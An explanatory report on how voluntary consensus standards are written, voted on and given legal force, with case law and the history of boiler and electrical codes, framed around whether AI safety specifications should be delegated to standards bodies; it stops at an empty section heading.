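# Voluntary consensus standards for safety-critical technologies, and whether AI safety specifications should be delegated to them

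## What a voluntary consensus standard is and how one is made

A voluntary consensus standard is a technical rule that a private body adopts under open, balanced procedures, and that nobody has to follow unless a law or contract requires it. Committees of manufacturers, engineers, officials and users have written such rules for boilers, household wiring, aircraft software, cars and toys, and governments often give the rules legal force. Governments must now decide whether to leave AI safety specifications to the same kind of committee. A standard usually takes years to write, while AI systems gain new abilities within months. Whether delegation would work depends on how competent the standards bodies are, how much of the avoidable risk their standards remove, how many firms follow them, how quickly committees can revise them and to whom the committees answer. It also depends on whether anyone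 yet knows enough about AI safety to write definite specifications.

The narrowest widely used definition of a standard comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines a standard as a document for common and repeated use that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. The people concerned must have reached consensus on the document, and a recognised body must have approved it. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, which draws on interviews with 50 AI standards experts, adopts this definition. The test is mainly procedural, so a lax rule can pass it as easily as a strict one.

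Circular A-119, issued by the US president's budget office to instruct federal agencies on the use of standards, lists five attributes that a voluntary consensus standards body must have (OMB, 2020). Openness means that interested parties can take part without discrimination, under procedures that outsiders can inspect. Balance means that a broad range of parties takes part and no single interest dominates the decisions. Due process means published procedures, adequate notice of meetings, enough time to study drafts and prepare objections, access to other participants' objections, and a fair way to settle conflicts. The fourth attribute is an impartial appeals process for anyone who thinks the body broke its own procedures. The fifth is consensus, which OMB defines as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

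Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, trace balance requirements to antitrust law, international trade law, public procurement and institutional norms. The antitrust concern is that competitors who agree on what a product must be like resemble a cartel, unless outsiders can take part, object and appeal.

The American National Standards Institute accredits other American standards bodies and approves their work, and its rules are more concrete than OMB's. Under the historical criterion for balance in ANSI (2025), no interest category holds more than a third of the seats on a committee for safety standards, or more than half for other standards. The body running the committee must at least consider having categories for producers, users and a general interest. If the committee is still unbalanced, the body must try to recruit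 more members, but it doesn't have to succeed. Nobody tests for dominance unless an interested party complains in writing. ANSI (2026) keeps these requirements unchanged.

ANSI also defines consensus as more than a simple majority, though not necessarily unanimity, after the committee has considered all objections and tried to resolve them. The current edition of the ISO/IEC Directives (2026) repeats the Guide 2 wording, which also requires that there be no "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". At ISO and IEC, the committee's chair judges which part is important, with the committee's secretary.

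### Neighbouring kinds of rule

Unlike a standard, a regulation is mandatory, though the same technical text can be both once a regulator adopts it. A voluntary government document is not necessarily a consensus standard. For example, NIST, the US federal measurement and standards agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The agency consulted widely on it, but no balanced committee voted on the text, so it is not a consensus standard.

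A de facto standard can arise without a committee. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) gives the example of CUDA, the software layer developers use to run computations on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia designed it alone, and for a time it was almost indispensable for training advanced AI models because so many people used it.

Companies with a common interest can also write a specification among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, publishes guidance and technical reports, and Roberts and Ziosi observe that such documents often serve the same purpose as formal standards. Mueller and Yoo count industry consortia as a kind of standards body. A consortium that picks its own members does not meet OMB's criterion for openness and probably does not meet its criterion for balance.

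Finally, a firm may call its own policy a standard. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) lists Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard as an example. It guides conduct only within Microsoft, which can change it without anyone else's agreement.

### Design, performance and process standards

A design standard prescribes a product's materials, dimensions or method of construction. For example, the US National Electrical Code requires 12-gauge or thicker copper wire on an ordinary 20-ampere household circuit. A performance standard specifies the result and leaves the method to the maker. Bicycle helmet standards, for example, limit the acceleration of a dummy head in a drop test, but makers can choose the shell and padding. OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible because they give firms more freedom.

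A process standard sets requirements for how an organisation works, not for its product. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard for organisations that build or use AI. It requires a firm to set a policy, assess the risks of its systems and audit its own work, but it does not set a level of safety that a model must reach.

Schiff compares procedural and performance standards by how well they can be audited. Auditors can more easily verify that a firm followed a procedure, but the firm may comply without changing much. Performance targets leave room for better methods, but they can be hard to audit and open to gaming. They also depend on measurements that people trust, which is their weak point for AI. Schiff cites ISO/IEC documents on testing robustness and assessing bias as moves towards performance standards, but notes that such documents often set no numerical thresholds. These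 two could not impose a threshold because both are Technical Reports, which ISO/IEC do not allow to contain requirements or even recommendations.

### From proposal to review

Suppose a country's national standards body wants an international standard for testing how reliably a chatbot refuses to help with making poisons. It can first ask the relevant committee to register a preliminary item, which allows up to 24 months to find out whether the subject is ready for a standard. It then submits a formal proposal, if possible with a first draft. The committee's participating members vote on the proposal. These are the national bodies that have committed to vote on every draft and contribute to the work. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four of them (five in a larger committee) must promise to provide experts. The vote takes 12 weeks, or eight if the chair shortens it.

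The experts form a working group and write the working draft. Once they agree, the text goes to the whole committee as a committee draft, normally for eight weeks. National bodies send comments, the committee has to respond to each one, and new drafts follow until the chair judges that the members have reached consensus. If the chair is in doubt, a two-thirds vote may settle the question. The chair can skip this stage when the working group already agrees.

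Every national body, including those outside the committee, then has 12 weeks to vote and comment on the enquiry draft. Members of the public usually comment through their national body at this stage. The American process is more direct, since ANSI requires public notice of the draft and a written answer, with reasons, to each objector. If the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical change, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the working group revises it, and the national bodies have six weeks to vote on a final draft, to which nobody may make technical changes. ISO or IEC then publishes the standard within six weeks.

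The official time limit is 36 months from when the committee registers the approved project to when the draft reaches the approval stage. ISO (2026) announced this limit as a single, stricter timeline replacing several older development tracks, under a common ISO and IEC rulebook that took effect on 5 October 2026. A committee may obtain one extension of up to 12 months. If the project misses that deadline too, the central office cancels it automatically.

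The standard periods for voting and comment add up to 38 weeks: 12 for the proposal, eight for the committee draft, 12 for the enquiry draft and six for the final one. The rules also allow a project that uses its extension and every later deadline to take more than four and a half years from the opening of the first ballot to publication. Time that laboratories spend comparing test results does not count towards the limit.

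Committees that need to publish quickly can issue documents with less standing than a full standard. ISO and IEC reserve the Publicly Available Specification for urgent market needs. It requires only a simple majority in an eight-week ballot, and the committee must convert it into another type of document or withdraw it within six years. ANSI permits a provisional standard, in specified circumstances, after a ballot as short as two weeks. Part of the time saved comes from reducing due process, since the committee need not try to resolve objections or offer an appeal before issuing the standard. A provisional standard expires after two years at most.

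After publication, the committee must keep the standard under review. From May 2027, each ISO standard will carry a stability date by which the committee must confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. For a first edition, that date can be no more than five years ahead. A confirmation can postpone the next date by up to 12 years, and ISO/IEC set no limit on the number of confirmations. ANSI's ordinary schedule is tighter. A committee must act within five years, and approval expires after ten if it has neither revised nor reaffirmed the standard.

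### Who pays and who attends

ISO and IEC count the cost of a standard as spending by national bodies, spending by the Geneva offices (funded mainly by dues from those bodies), travel, and experts' time. Employers usually pay for the last two. ANSI takes this into account when it assesses a committee's balance, normally classifying members by the business or other interests of the employer or sponsor they represent. A firm that expects to sell under a standard has an obvious reason to pay for an engineer's weeks in meetings, while a charity has to find the money elsewhere. ANSI forbids undue financial barriers, and OMB asks agencies to consider whether fees and the ways of participating make it harder for small firms, public interest groups and the general public to take part.

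Only national bodies vote at ISO. Companies and campaigners take part through their national body, which appoints experts to working groups and forms a national position. An international non-profit organisation can also apply for liaison status, which requires the approval of two-thirds of the participating members voting. It may then send experts to a working group. Some liaison organisations may also comment on drafts and attend committee meetings, but none can vote. It is hard to establish how the seats are divided in practice because many standards bodies do not disclose who proposed or drafted a given standard, which is partly why Roberts and Ziosi used interviews.

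### Counting the votes

An enquiry draft or final draft passes at ISO if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions do not count.

| For | Against | Abstaining | Share in favour | Share against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 4 | 77% | 23% | passes |
| 20 | 7 | 3 | 74% | 26% | fails |
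| 20 | 8 | 2 | 71% | 29% | fails |

If two of the four abstainers vote against, 8 of 28 votes are negative and the draft fails. It also fails if only one does, with 7 of 27 votes negative. A negative vote counts only if it comes with technical comments, so if one of the seven opponents in the middle row gives no technical reason, the tally returns to 6 of 26 and the draft passes.

When only participating members vote, the two-thirds condition has no effect, because the quarter limit already requires at least 75% in favour. It can matter when other national bodies also vote. If participating members split 20 to 11 and another 20 national bodies vote yes, opponents hold only 22% of all votes, but the draft fails because 65% of participating members is short of two-thirds.

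ISO's and ANSI's rules both allow a committee to override an entire interest group. For example, an American committee of 20 might have three members, or 15%, from civil society organisations. All three think the draft is too weak and vote no, while the other 17 vote yes. ANSI's example of a sufficient vote is one in which a majority of members take part and two-thirds of those voting approve; here 85% approve. The committee must consider the three objections, try to resolve them, explain its decision in writing and show any unresolved objections to all members, who may change their votes. It may then declare consensus. Even an interest group that held its full third of the seats could be outvoted, since the other two-thirds would be just enough to approve the draft.

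The three could appeal, but the appeal ANSI guarantees is about procedure, including whether the committee gave a technical issue a fair hearing. A committee that heard the objection fairly has met that requirement, even if it rejected the objection. ANSI's review board must still refuse a standard that is contrary to the public interest, but that is much harder for an objector to show than that a stricter standard would have been better.

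At ISO, the chair and secretary would first decide whether the objectors represent an important part of the interests concerned. If so, the chair and secretary must try in good faith to resolve the opposition, but they need not succeed, and ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is not a right of veto. The final vote is by country, so it might not reflect the objection. If civil society members made up 15% of every national committee and lost the argument in each, every country could still vote yes. ISO/IEC encourage a national body to abstain when it lacks a national consensus, but abstentions are not counted.

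## How governments hand technical decisions to standards bodies

A standard that passes these votes gains legal effect only when a government or court uses it. Delegation is a government's decision to let a standards body set technical content that then has legal effect. The ways of giving a standard legal effect differ in how much control the state keeps.

The state keeps the most control when courts treat a standard only as evidence of reasonable care. If a ladder collapses and its owner sues, the maker can show the jury that the ladder met the industry's standard, but the jury may still find the maker negligent. US courts have long refused to let an industry define its own legal duty. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a gale that a radio forecast would have warned them about. An appeals court found the tugs unseaworthy because they had no working radio receivers,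 even though most tug owners did not supply receivers.

A regulator can incorporate a standard by reference, which means writing its title and date into a regulation. Everyone the regulation covers must then follow that edition. Under a presumption of conformity, a product that meets a listed standard counts as meeting the law, but its maker may prove compliance in another way. A legislature can also order a regulator to defer, on a particular risk, to any private standard that meets certain conditions. The regulator then cannot write a stricter rule.

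| Form | Who decides whether the standard is good enough | Can a firm depart from it? | Effect of a new edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of reasonable care | A judge or jury, after the harm | Yes, at the risk of losing a lawsuit | A court can consider it at once |
| Incorporation by reference | The regulator, before adopting it | Only if the regulation allows an alternative | None until the regulator acts |
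| Presumption of conformity | The European Commission, before listing it | Yes, if the firm can prove compliance another way | No presumption until the Commission lists it |
| Duty to defer | The regulator, which must accept an adequate standard | Yes | Firms can follow it without government approval |

### The American preference for private standards

The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires U.S. federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. An agency may use something else if the consensus standard would conflict with the law or be "otherwise impractical". The head of the agency must then send an explanation to the Office of Management and Budget, which must summarise these explanations for Congress every year.

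Agencies have considerable discretion to decide that a standard is "impractical". In the 2016 revision of Circular A-119, OMB defines the term to include a standard that would be inadequate for the agency's purpose or less useful than another standard. Agencies also keep their authority to decide how much risk is acceptable and how much protection the public should have. An agency can therefore adopt a private test method while public authorities set the pass mark. Under US rules, for example, laboratories measure formaldehyde emissions from plywood with methods from ASTM International, a private standards body, but Congress set the limits.

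OMB advises agencies to examine standards that depend on less objective judgements more closely than measurement and testing standards based mainly on empirical work. It also tells them to consider how much knowledge and technology have changed since the committee last revised the standard. If no suitable consensus standard exists, an agency can write a standard itself, ask a standards body to develop one, or use a private specification developed outside the consensus process.

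The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their product regulations on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete. Members may depart from a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to pursue a legitimate objective.

### When an agency must defer

Congress gave the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods, much less freedom. Under a 1981 amendment, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, the CPSC must rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own rule if compliance with the standard would eliminate or "adequately reduce" the risk of injury, and if substantial compliance is likely.

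Suppose the CPSC is considering a rule for portable heaters that start fires when they tip over. It publishes a notice inviting anyone to submit an existing standard or a plan to develop one. If the heater industry submits a standard that meets both conditions, the CPSC must take public comments, end its own rulemaking and announce that it will rely on the standard. The industry cannot end the rulemaking with a promise or a draft, because a 1990 amendment requires the standards body to have given the standard its final approval.

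Under the U.S. Code, the CPSC can continue with its own rule only if it finds that the rule is the least burdensome one that would prevent or adequately reduce the risk, and that the expected benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs. If makers have already adopted and implemented a voluntary standard, the agency must also find that the standard probably won't reduce the risk adequately or that too few firms are likely to comply.

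Neither condition requires the CPSC to compare the voluntary standard with what a mandatory rule could achieve. If tipping heaters injure 100 people a year, and the voluntary standard prevents 60% of injuries from the 90% of heaters that follow it, the standard prevents 54 injuries a year. A stricter mandatory rule might prevent 85, but the CPSC cannot issue one if it considers a 60% reduction adequate and 90% compliance substantial. Congress set no figure for either condition, so much depends on what the agency considers adequate, and its decisions have varied from product to product.

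Once the CPSC relies on a voluntary standard, federal law requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to tell the agency if they learn that a product fails to meet it. Congress also told the CPSC to devise ways of monitoring compliance. But in 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the CPSC did not routinely track compliance with voluntary standards, although industry participants generally considered compliance high. The agency therefore did not regularly check the forecasts of compliance on which the second condition rested.

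### Europe's New Approach

Until the mid-1980s, the European Community tried to harmonise product rules by writing the technical details into its directives. Ministers from every member state had to agree on each one, and negotiations could last for years. In a resolution of May 1985, the Council adopted the New Approach, under which legislation would state only the essential safety requirements and European standards bodies would write the technical specifications. The specifications would remain voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that a product following them met the law.

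EU law, for example, requires that toys for small children have no parts the children could swallow or inhale. The harmonised standard turns this into a test, which a toy for a child under three fails if any loose part fits entirely inside a cylinder about 32 mm across. A committee chose the cylinder's size, which is partly a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

A maker whose toy follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements can declare that it complies with the law without an outside examination. The standards are voluntary, but a maker that uses another method must spend the time and money to have an approved body examine the design.

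Under the current rules, set out in Regulation 1025/2012, the European Commission can ask CEN, CENELEC (for electrical products) or ETSI (for telecommunications) to write a standard. The Commission sets the requirements and a deadline after consulting the standards bodies and a committee of member states. The body then has a month to accept or refuse the request. The Commission also subsidises organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests, which covers part of the cost that keeps such groups out of committees elsewhere. A 2022 amendment reserved the key votes on requested standards for representatives of national standards bodies. It mainly affected ETSI, where companies, including non-European ones, vote directly.

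When the draft is ready, the Commission and the standards body assess whether it fulfils the request. The Commission must then decide whether the standard satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. The Commission can refuse to publish the reference or exclude some clauses from the presumption. Later, a member state or the European Parliament can object that a standard falls short, and the Commission can withdraw the reference. The Commission can't rewrite the text, so if it rejects a standard, it has to wait for the committee to revise it unless the law provides a fallback. The EU's AI Act relies on the same system.

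The European Commission has more control over the agenda than the CPSC does because it requests the standard in advance. It also doesn't have to accept a standard merely because most of the industry will follow it.

### Why a dated reference freezes

A regulation that incorporates a standard normally names one edition. When the committee publishes a better one, the regulation still refers to the old text until the agency amends it. This prevents a private committee from changing the law without public scrutiny, but the agency may take decades to act.

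The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in American workplaces, took many of its first rules from private standards. OSHA (2004) recounts that Congress gave it two years to adopt consensus standards without the usual public notice and comment, so that it could start protecting workers immediately. Congress provided no equally quick way to update them, so after the two years OSHA had to put changes through ordinary rulemaking. By 2004 its rules for general industry, shipyards and ports referred to about 200 consensus standards. OSHA had never updated the vast majority of the rules it adopted in those first two years, and many of the standards they cited were out of print.

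On 29 May 1971, OSHA adopted its rule for forklifts and similar trucks, based mainly on a 1969 standard. OSHA's *Powered Industrial Trucks Design Standard Update* (2022) notes that the standard's developers revised it twelve times before the agency proposed to update its rule. They also moved driverless vehicles and rough-terrain forklifts into separate standards. The proposal would update only the design and construction requirements. Rules that cite the standard for other matters, such as operating and maintaining trucks on construction sites, would still refer to the 1969 edition.

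Manufacturers adopted newer editions of the standard without waiting for OSHA to do so. A high-lift truck built in 1990, for example, would typically have followed the 1988 edition. OSHA's outdated reference therefore did less harm to the design of new trucks than its age suggests. But the 1969 edition remained the legal minimum, and an employer could lawfully buy a new truck that met only that edition. Any improvement beyond it depended on manufacturers and their customers.

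OSHA partly remedied this by treating an employer's departure from the old edition as trivial if the employer followed a newer one that protected workers at least as well. Somebody still had to find both editions and compare them. Nearly all the standards bodies OSHA consulted said the current editions were safer. They had an interest in saying so, since they sell the new editions, but several also supplied copies and offered technical help.

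Even deleting an obsolete reference can be slow. In November 2004, OSHA tried to revoke some through a fast procedure reserved for uncontroversial changes. The workplace safety magazine ISHN reports in *OSHA withdraws consensus standards rule* that the agency withdrew the rule after deciding to treat one comment as a significant objection. OSHA (2005) then removed the references, five in all, through an ordinary final rule about ten months after its first attempt.

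On 13 August 2026, eCFR's *Incorporation by reference*, the government's online list of standards that bind construction employers, still included the 1969 forklift standard and the 1968 boiler code. OSHA cannot enforce another edition until it publishes a notice. OSHA's *Incorporation by reference*, the list for general industry, includes six editions of one section of the boiler code published between 1949 and 1962. Both lists also contain newer material, such as a 2009 standard for hard hats, so OSHA does update some references. The forklift update had reached the final rule stage by autumn 2025, according to an agenda reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller in *OSHA construction agency rule list*.

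OMB now advises agencies to review each incorporated standard every three to five years, or sooner if technology or an urgent safety problem requires it. For some consumer products, Congress has gone further and made revisions mandatory automatically unless the CPSC objects in time. The 1990 law that made a safety standard for automatic garage doors mandatory gave the agency 30 days to object to later revisions of the rules against trapping people. A 2008 law on child-resistant petrol cans allowed 60 days. For cribs, strollers and other durable nursery products, the CPSC has 90 days to object that a revision does not improve safety. Otherwise the revision takes effect 180 days after the standards body notifies the agency.

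Automatic updating keeps the law from freezing at an old edition of a standard, but it gives the standards body more control. If an understaffed agency misses the deadline to object, a bad revision may become law, whereas under a dated reference the risk is that the agency fails to adopt a good one. For garage doors, Congress also guarded against inaction by the standards body. If Underwriters Laboratories did not require an additional protection against trapping by 1 June 1992, the CPSC had to begin writing its own rule and finish it by 31 October.

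### What courts have demanded of standards bodies

Interpreting a standard can confer as much power as writing it. In the late 1960s, McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for fuel cutoffs, which shut off a boiler's burner when the water runs low. In 1971 Hydrolevel, a small competitor that sold a cutoff with a time delay, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the relevant part of the boiler code for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

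He and his colleagues met the committee's chairman and planned to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a delay complied with the code. As they expected, ASME's staff passed the enquiry to the chairman, who drafted a reply without consulting the full committee. The reply implied that such a device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product. Few customers could ignore a letter from ASME, because 46 states had adopted the boiler code by that time.

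The US Supreme Court ruled six to three in *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) that ASME was liable under antitrust law. ASME had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it, but its officers had acted with its apparent authority. The majority reasoned that liability would encourage standards bodies to prevent such abuses, which they were well placed to do. The decision exposed standards bodies to triple damages for what their volunteers did in their name. In 2004, Congress limited claims to actual damages where a standards body has notified the antitrust authorities of its work. Congress did not extend this protection to the companies that take part in committees.

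*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from the abuse of an open vote on a safety standard. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) writes the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt with few changes. A committee had approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and members at the 1980 annual meeting had to confirm it. Steel conduit producers recruited 230 people to join NFPA and vote against the proposal, and spent more than $100,000 on their membership and attendance. Allied Tube, the largest producer, recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

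NFPA's board rejected an appeal because the producers had circumvented its rules without breaking them. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, sued Allied Tube and won $3.8 million in damages before trebling. Allied Tube argued that influencing a code that governments routinely copy was a form of lobbying, which antitrust law protects. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 7–2. The damages covered only the harm the private code caused in the marketplace, not any harm from governments adopting it, and the Court held that a company with a financial interest has no immunity for that marketplace harm when it votes on a private standard.

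The ruling gave the balance and due process requirements legal weight, since a firm that follows a standards body's rules to the letter can still be liable if it corrupts the process. NFPA now requires people to have been members for at least 180 days before they can vote at its technical meeting. But both decisions protect competitors, and antitrust law offers little to a consumer group that loses a fair vote on a standard it considers too weak.

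The leading European cases concern the legal status of a standard's text. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the floors. Elliott sued for breach of contract, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. The Irish Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the EU court had the power to interpret a text written by CEN, a private body.

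In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published. Such a standard forms part of EU law because the Commission requests and supervises it, and publication gives it legal effects. The standard did not decide the Irish case, which concerned stone sold for construction. The presumption that products meeting the standard comply with EU requirements concerned access to the European market, and the Irish courts could apply their own rules to decide whether the stone was fit to sell. The judgment also increased the Commission's responsibility for the standards whose references it publishes. The Commission adopted more formal checks on drafts and began publishing references through legally binding decisions, and industry groups complained that this delayed standards.

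If a standard is part of the law, people have a strong claim to read it without paying. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, including their copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

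The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024). It held that the rule of law and the principle of transparency created an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need to know what the law requires of them and whether others are complying. It did not decide whether harmonised standards can be copyrighted. The decision nevertheless threatens sales of standards, which help pay for writing them. Many European standards reproduce international texts, and ISO and IEC sued the Commission later in 2024 over its decision to release some of these standards.

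American law has also moved toward free access to standards, though on different grounds. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington held that Public.Resource.Org could post free online copies of standards incorporated into law, because its non-commercial copying was fair use. The standards bodies kept their copyrights, and the court did not order them or the government to publish anything.

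## Where consensus standards have made technology safer

Giving a private rule legal force helps only if the rule works. A committee is technically competent if it can find and write down a rule that reduces harm when people follow it. A competent committee may still be slow, or choose a lenient limit to save money even when it knows how to prevent an accident. Steam boilers are the classic example of a hazard that engineers learned to control with a written code.

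### Boiler explosions and the first code

In 1880, 170 steam boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) took these figures from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which kept a national list. Sawmills and other woodworking plants had the most explosions, with 47. *Steam*, a handbook from the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox, lists 198 explosions in 1887 and gives a similar ten-year average. The true totals were probably higher, since some explosions went unrecorded.

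Steam pressures were also rising. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives a typical rating of 30 pounds per square inch (psi) in 1850 and 80 psi in 1890, and notes that many users turned up the pressure to get more work out of their boilers.

On land, insurers acted before governments did. Hartford opened in 1866, a year after the boilers of the steamboat Sultana exploded and killed more than a thousand people. Design World credits the company's inspectors with setting high standards for construction and inspection. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* (1869) complained that state inspection amounted to almost nothing, and called for a law to stop owners from running a condemned boiler even one more day.

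On 10 March 1905, an old backup boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The explosion and the fires that followed killed 58 people and injured 117. According to ASME's *Engineering History*, no state had a legal code for boilers before then. Massachusetts responded by creating a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which included representatives of boiler users, makers, insurers and operating engineers. The board published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*.

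Ohio followed in 1911, and manufacturers saw that they might have to follow different rules in every state. That year ASME appointed a committee of seven to write a uniform code. Its members were two boiler makers, two professors, a materials manufacturer, an insurance engineer and a consulting engineer. ASME published the first edition in 1915 as a single 114-page book.

ASME could not force anyone to use the code, so an industry society lobbied state legislatures to adopt it. In 1919, state and city boiler inspectors formed a national board, partly so that a boiler approved in one state could enter another without a second inspection. An authorised inspector, often employed by an insurer, now checks a boiler during construction, and the maker may stamp it with ASME's mark only if it passes. Adoption took decades, but nearly every state had made the code law by the time of the Hydrolevel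 dispute.

### What a mature specification looks like

The modern code has a short formula for the wall of a cylindrical pressure vessel:

t = PR / (SE − 0.6P)

Here t is the minimum wall thickness in inches, P is the internal pressure in psi, and R is the inside radius in inches. S is the highest stress, in psi, that the code allows in the steel. E is the joint efficiency, a number no greater than 1 that accounts for weakness in the welded seam.

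Most of the formula follows from balancing two forces on a cylinder cut lengthwise into halves. On each inch of length, the pressure pushes the halves apart with a force of 2RP. The steel along the two cut edges has an area of 2t, so it can hold the halves together with a force of 2tS. Setting the forces equal gives t = PR/S. The code then multiplies S by E to allow for the seam. It also subtracts 0.6P, which makes the wall slightly thicker, because the stress is highest at the inner surface and the simple calculation gives only an average.

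For a vessel with a pressure (P) of 150 psi, a radius (R) of 30 inches, an allowed stress (S) of 20,000 psi and a joint efficiency (E) of 0.85, PR is 4,500 and SE − 0.6P is 16,910. Dividing the first by the second shows that the wall must be at least 0.27 inches thick, plus an allowance for corrosion. The designer must use a different formula if the wall is thicker than half the radius or the pressure exceeds 0.385SE.

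The main safety margin is built into S. A common grade of vessel steel breaks at about 70,000 psi, and the code divides that figure by 3.5 to get an S of 20,000 psi. A separate check keeps the stress well below the point at which the steel stretches permanently. The first code used a divisor of five. ASME reduced it to four during the Second World War to save steel, later made that change permanent, and lowered the divisor to 3.5 in 1999. The table applies each divisor to the same vessel.

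| Divisor | Allowed stress | Minimum wall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14,000 psi | 0.38 in |
| 4 | 17,500 psi | 0.30 in |
| 3.5 | 20,000 psi | 0.27 in |

The vessel needs 30% less steel than it would under the original divisor. ASME could justify the smaller margin because steel had become more uniform, welding had improved, and engineers had better ways to test for brittleness and find hidden cracks. The larger margin had partly compensated for what engineers could not measure in 1915.

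The joint efficiency, E, likewise allows a thinner wall when the maker inspects more. For the best type of welded seam, E is 1 if the maker X-rays the whole seam, which gives a minimum wall of 0.23 inches. E is 0.85 if the maker X-rays samples, which gives 0.27 inches, and 0.70 if it takes no X-rays, which gives 0.32 inches. A maker can pay for more inspection or for more steel, and an inspector can check either choice with ordinary instruments.

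### How much of the improvement belongs to the code

ACHR News' *Boiler accident reports to err is human* reports 127 deaths from boiler and pressure-vessel accidents in North America in the ten years to 2001, or just under 13 a year. Relative to population, that is about a hundredth of the American death rate in 1880. Accident totals are harder to compare because the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors' count, 2,087 incidents in 1996, includes many failures far less serious than an explosion.

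The death counts are more than a century apart, and much besides the code changed in between. Factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, so fewer people worked beside a boiler. Makers replaced riveted seams with welded ones and added automatic controls. Injury law also changed. In 1873 a New York court held that when a boiler exploded onto a neighbour's land, its owner owed nothing unless someone had been negligent. Starting in 1911, the year ASME appointed its committee, states made employers compensate injured workers regardless of fault, which gave factory owners and their insurers a new reason to prevent explosions.

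*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* uses data on steamboat explosions, deaths and traffic to test two federal safety laws. The 1838 law had no dramatic effect, while the 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first. But boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning, and federal research on boiler technology may have helped more than regulation did. Anyone who compared only the years before and after 1852 would credit the law with part of an older trend.

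Insurance without a legal code, however, does not seem to have been enough. Hartford had been inspecting boilers for two decades by 1887, yet the national total was higher than in 1880. The number of boilers was growing quickly, so the risk from each one may still have fallen.

The causes of recent deaths are better evidence for the code, because bad construction, the first code's main target, had become a minor cause by 2000. Bulk Transporter's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Post Increase* reports that burner failures killed seven people that year and faulty design or fabrication killed one. Six other deaths were unexplained or still under investigation. Operator error and poor maintenance were the chief causes of accidents.

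Assigning the code a percentage of the credit would be arbitrary. Inspectors need a rule to check against, and makers can ignore a rule that nobody checks, so the code and the inspection laws probably achieved more together than the sum of what each would have achieved alone. Comparing explosion rates per boiler between states that adopted the code early and those that adopted it late would be more informative than national totals.

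### Electricity, fire and insurers' money

Insurers had an even larger role in electrical safety. In 1893 they hired William Merrill, a young engineer, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. Many of the installations were new and untested, but UL Research Institutes' *Our History* reports that the fair ran without a major electrical fire. Merrill then opened a laboratory with $350 of equipment. Brady's *129 Years* dates the laboratory's first test report to 24 March 1894.

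The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). It published its first list of approved electrical devices in 1898, and approved products carried a label. *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* states in its 1901 charter that UL would test appliances under contracts with their makers and recommend them to insurers. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurance companies, sponsored UL. Insurers had a direct financial interest in the results because they paid for fire damage.

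Insurers also led the founding of NFPA in 1896, after installers around Boston had faced nine sets of rules for sprinkler pipes. Electricians had at least five competing wiring codes until the National Electrical Code replaced them in 1897. NFPA took charge of that code in 1911.

Laws and customers later made UL's standards hard to avoid. Cheit (1990), in *Setting Safety Standards*, notes that cities wrote them into building codes and large retailers into purchase orders. UL also inspected factories about four times a year if their firms used its label. In 1984, manufacturers put the label on more than 2.5 billion products.

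UL's competence came mainly from its own engineers. When a maker submitted a new kind of product, the engineers drafted an unpublished standard, used it to test products and revised it with experience. UL had certified wood stoves in this way for more than 25 years before it circulated its standard for comment in 1978. The consultation changed few of the provisions that mattered for safety. This history is stronger evidence for the value of a laboratory that tests products every day than for the value of balanced committees.

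### Private and public standards for the same hazards

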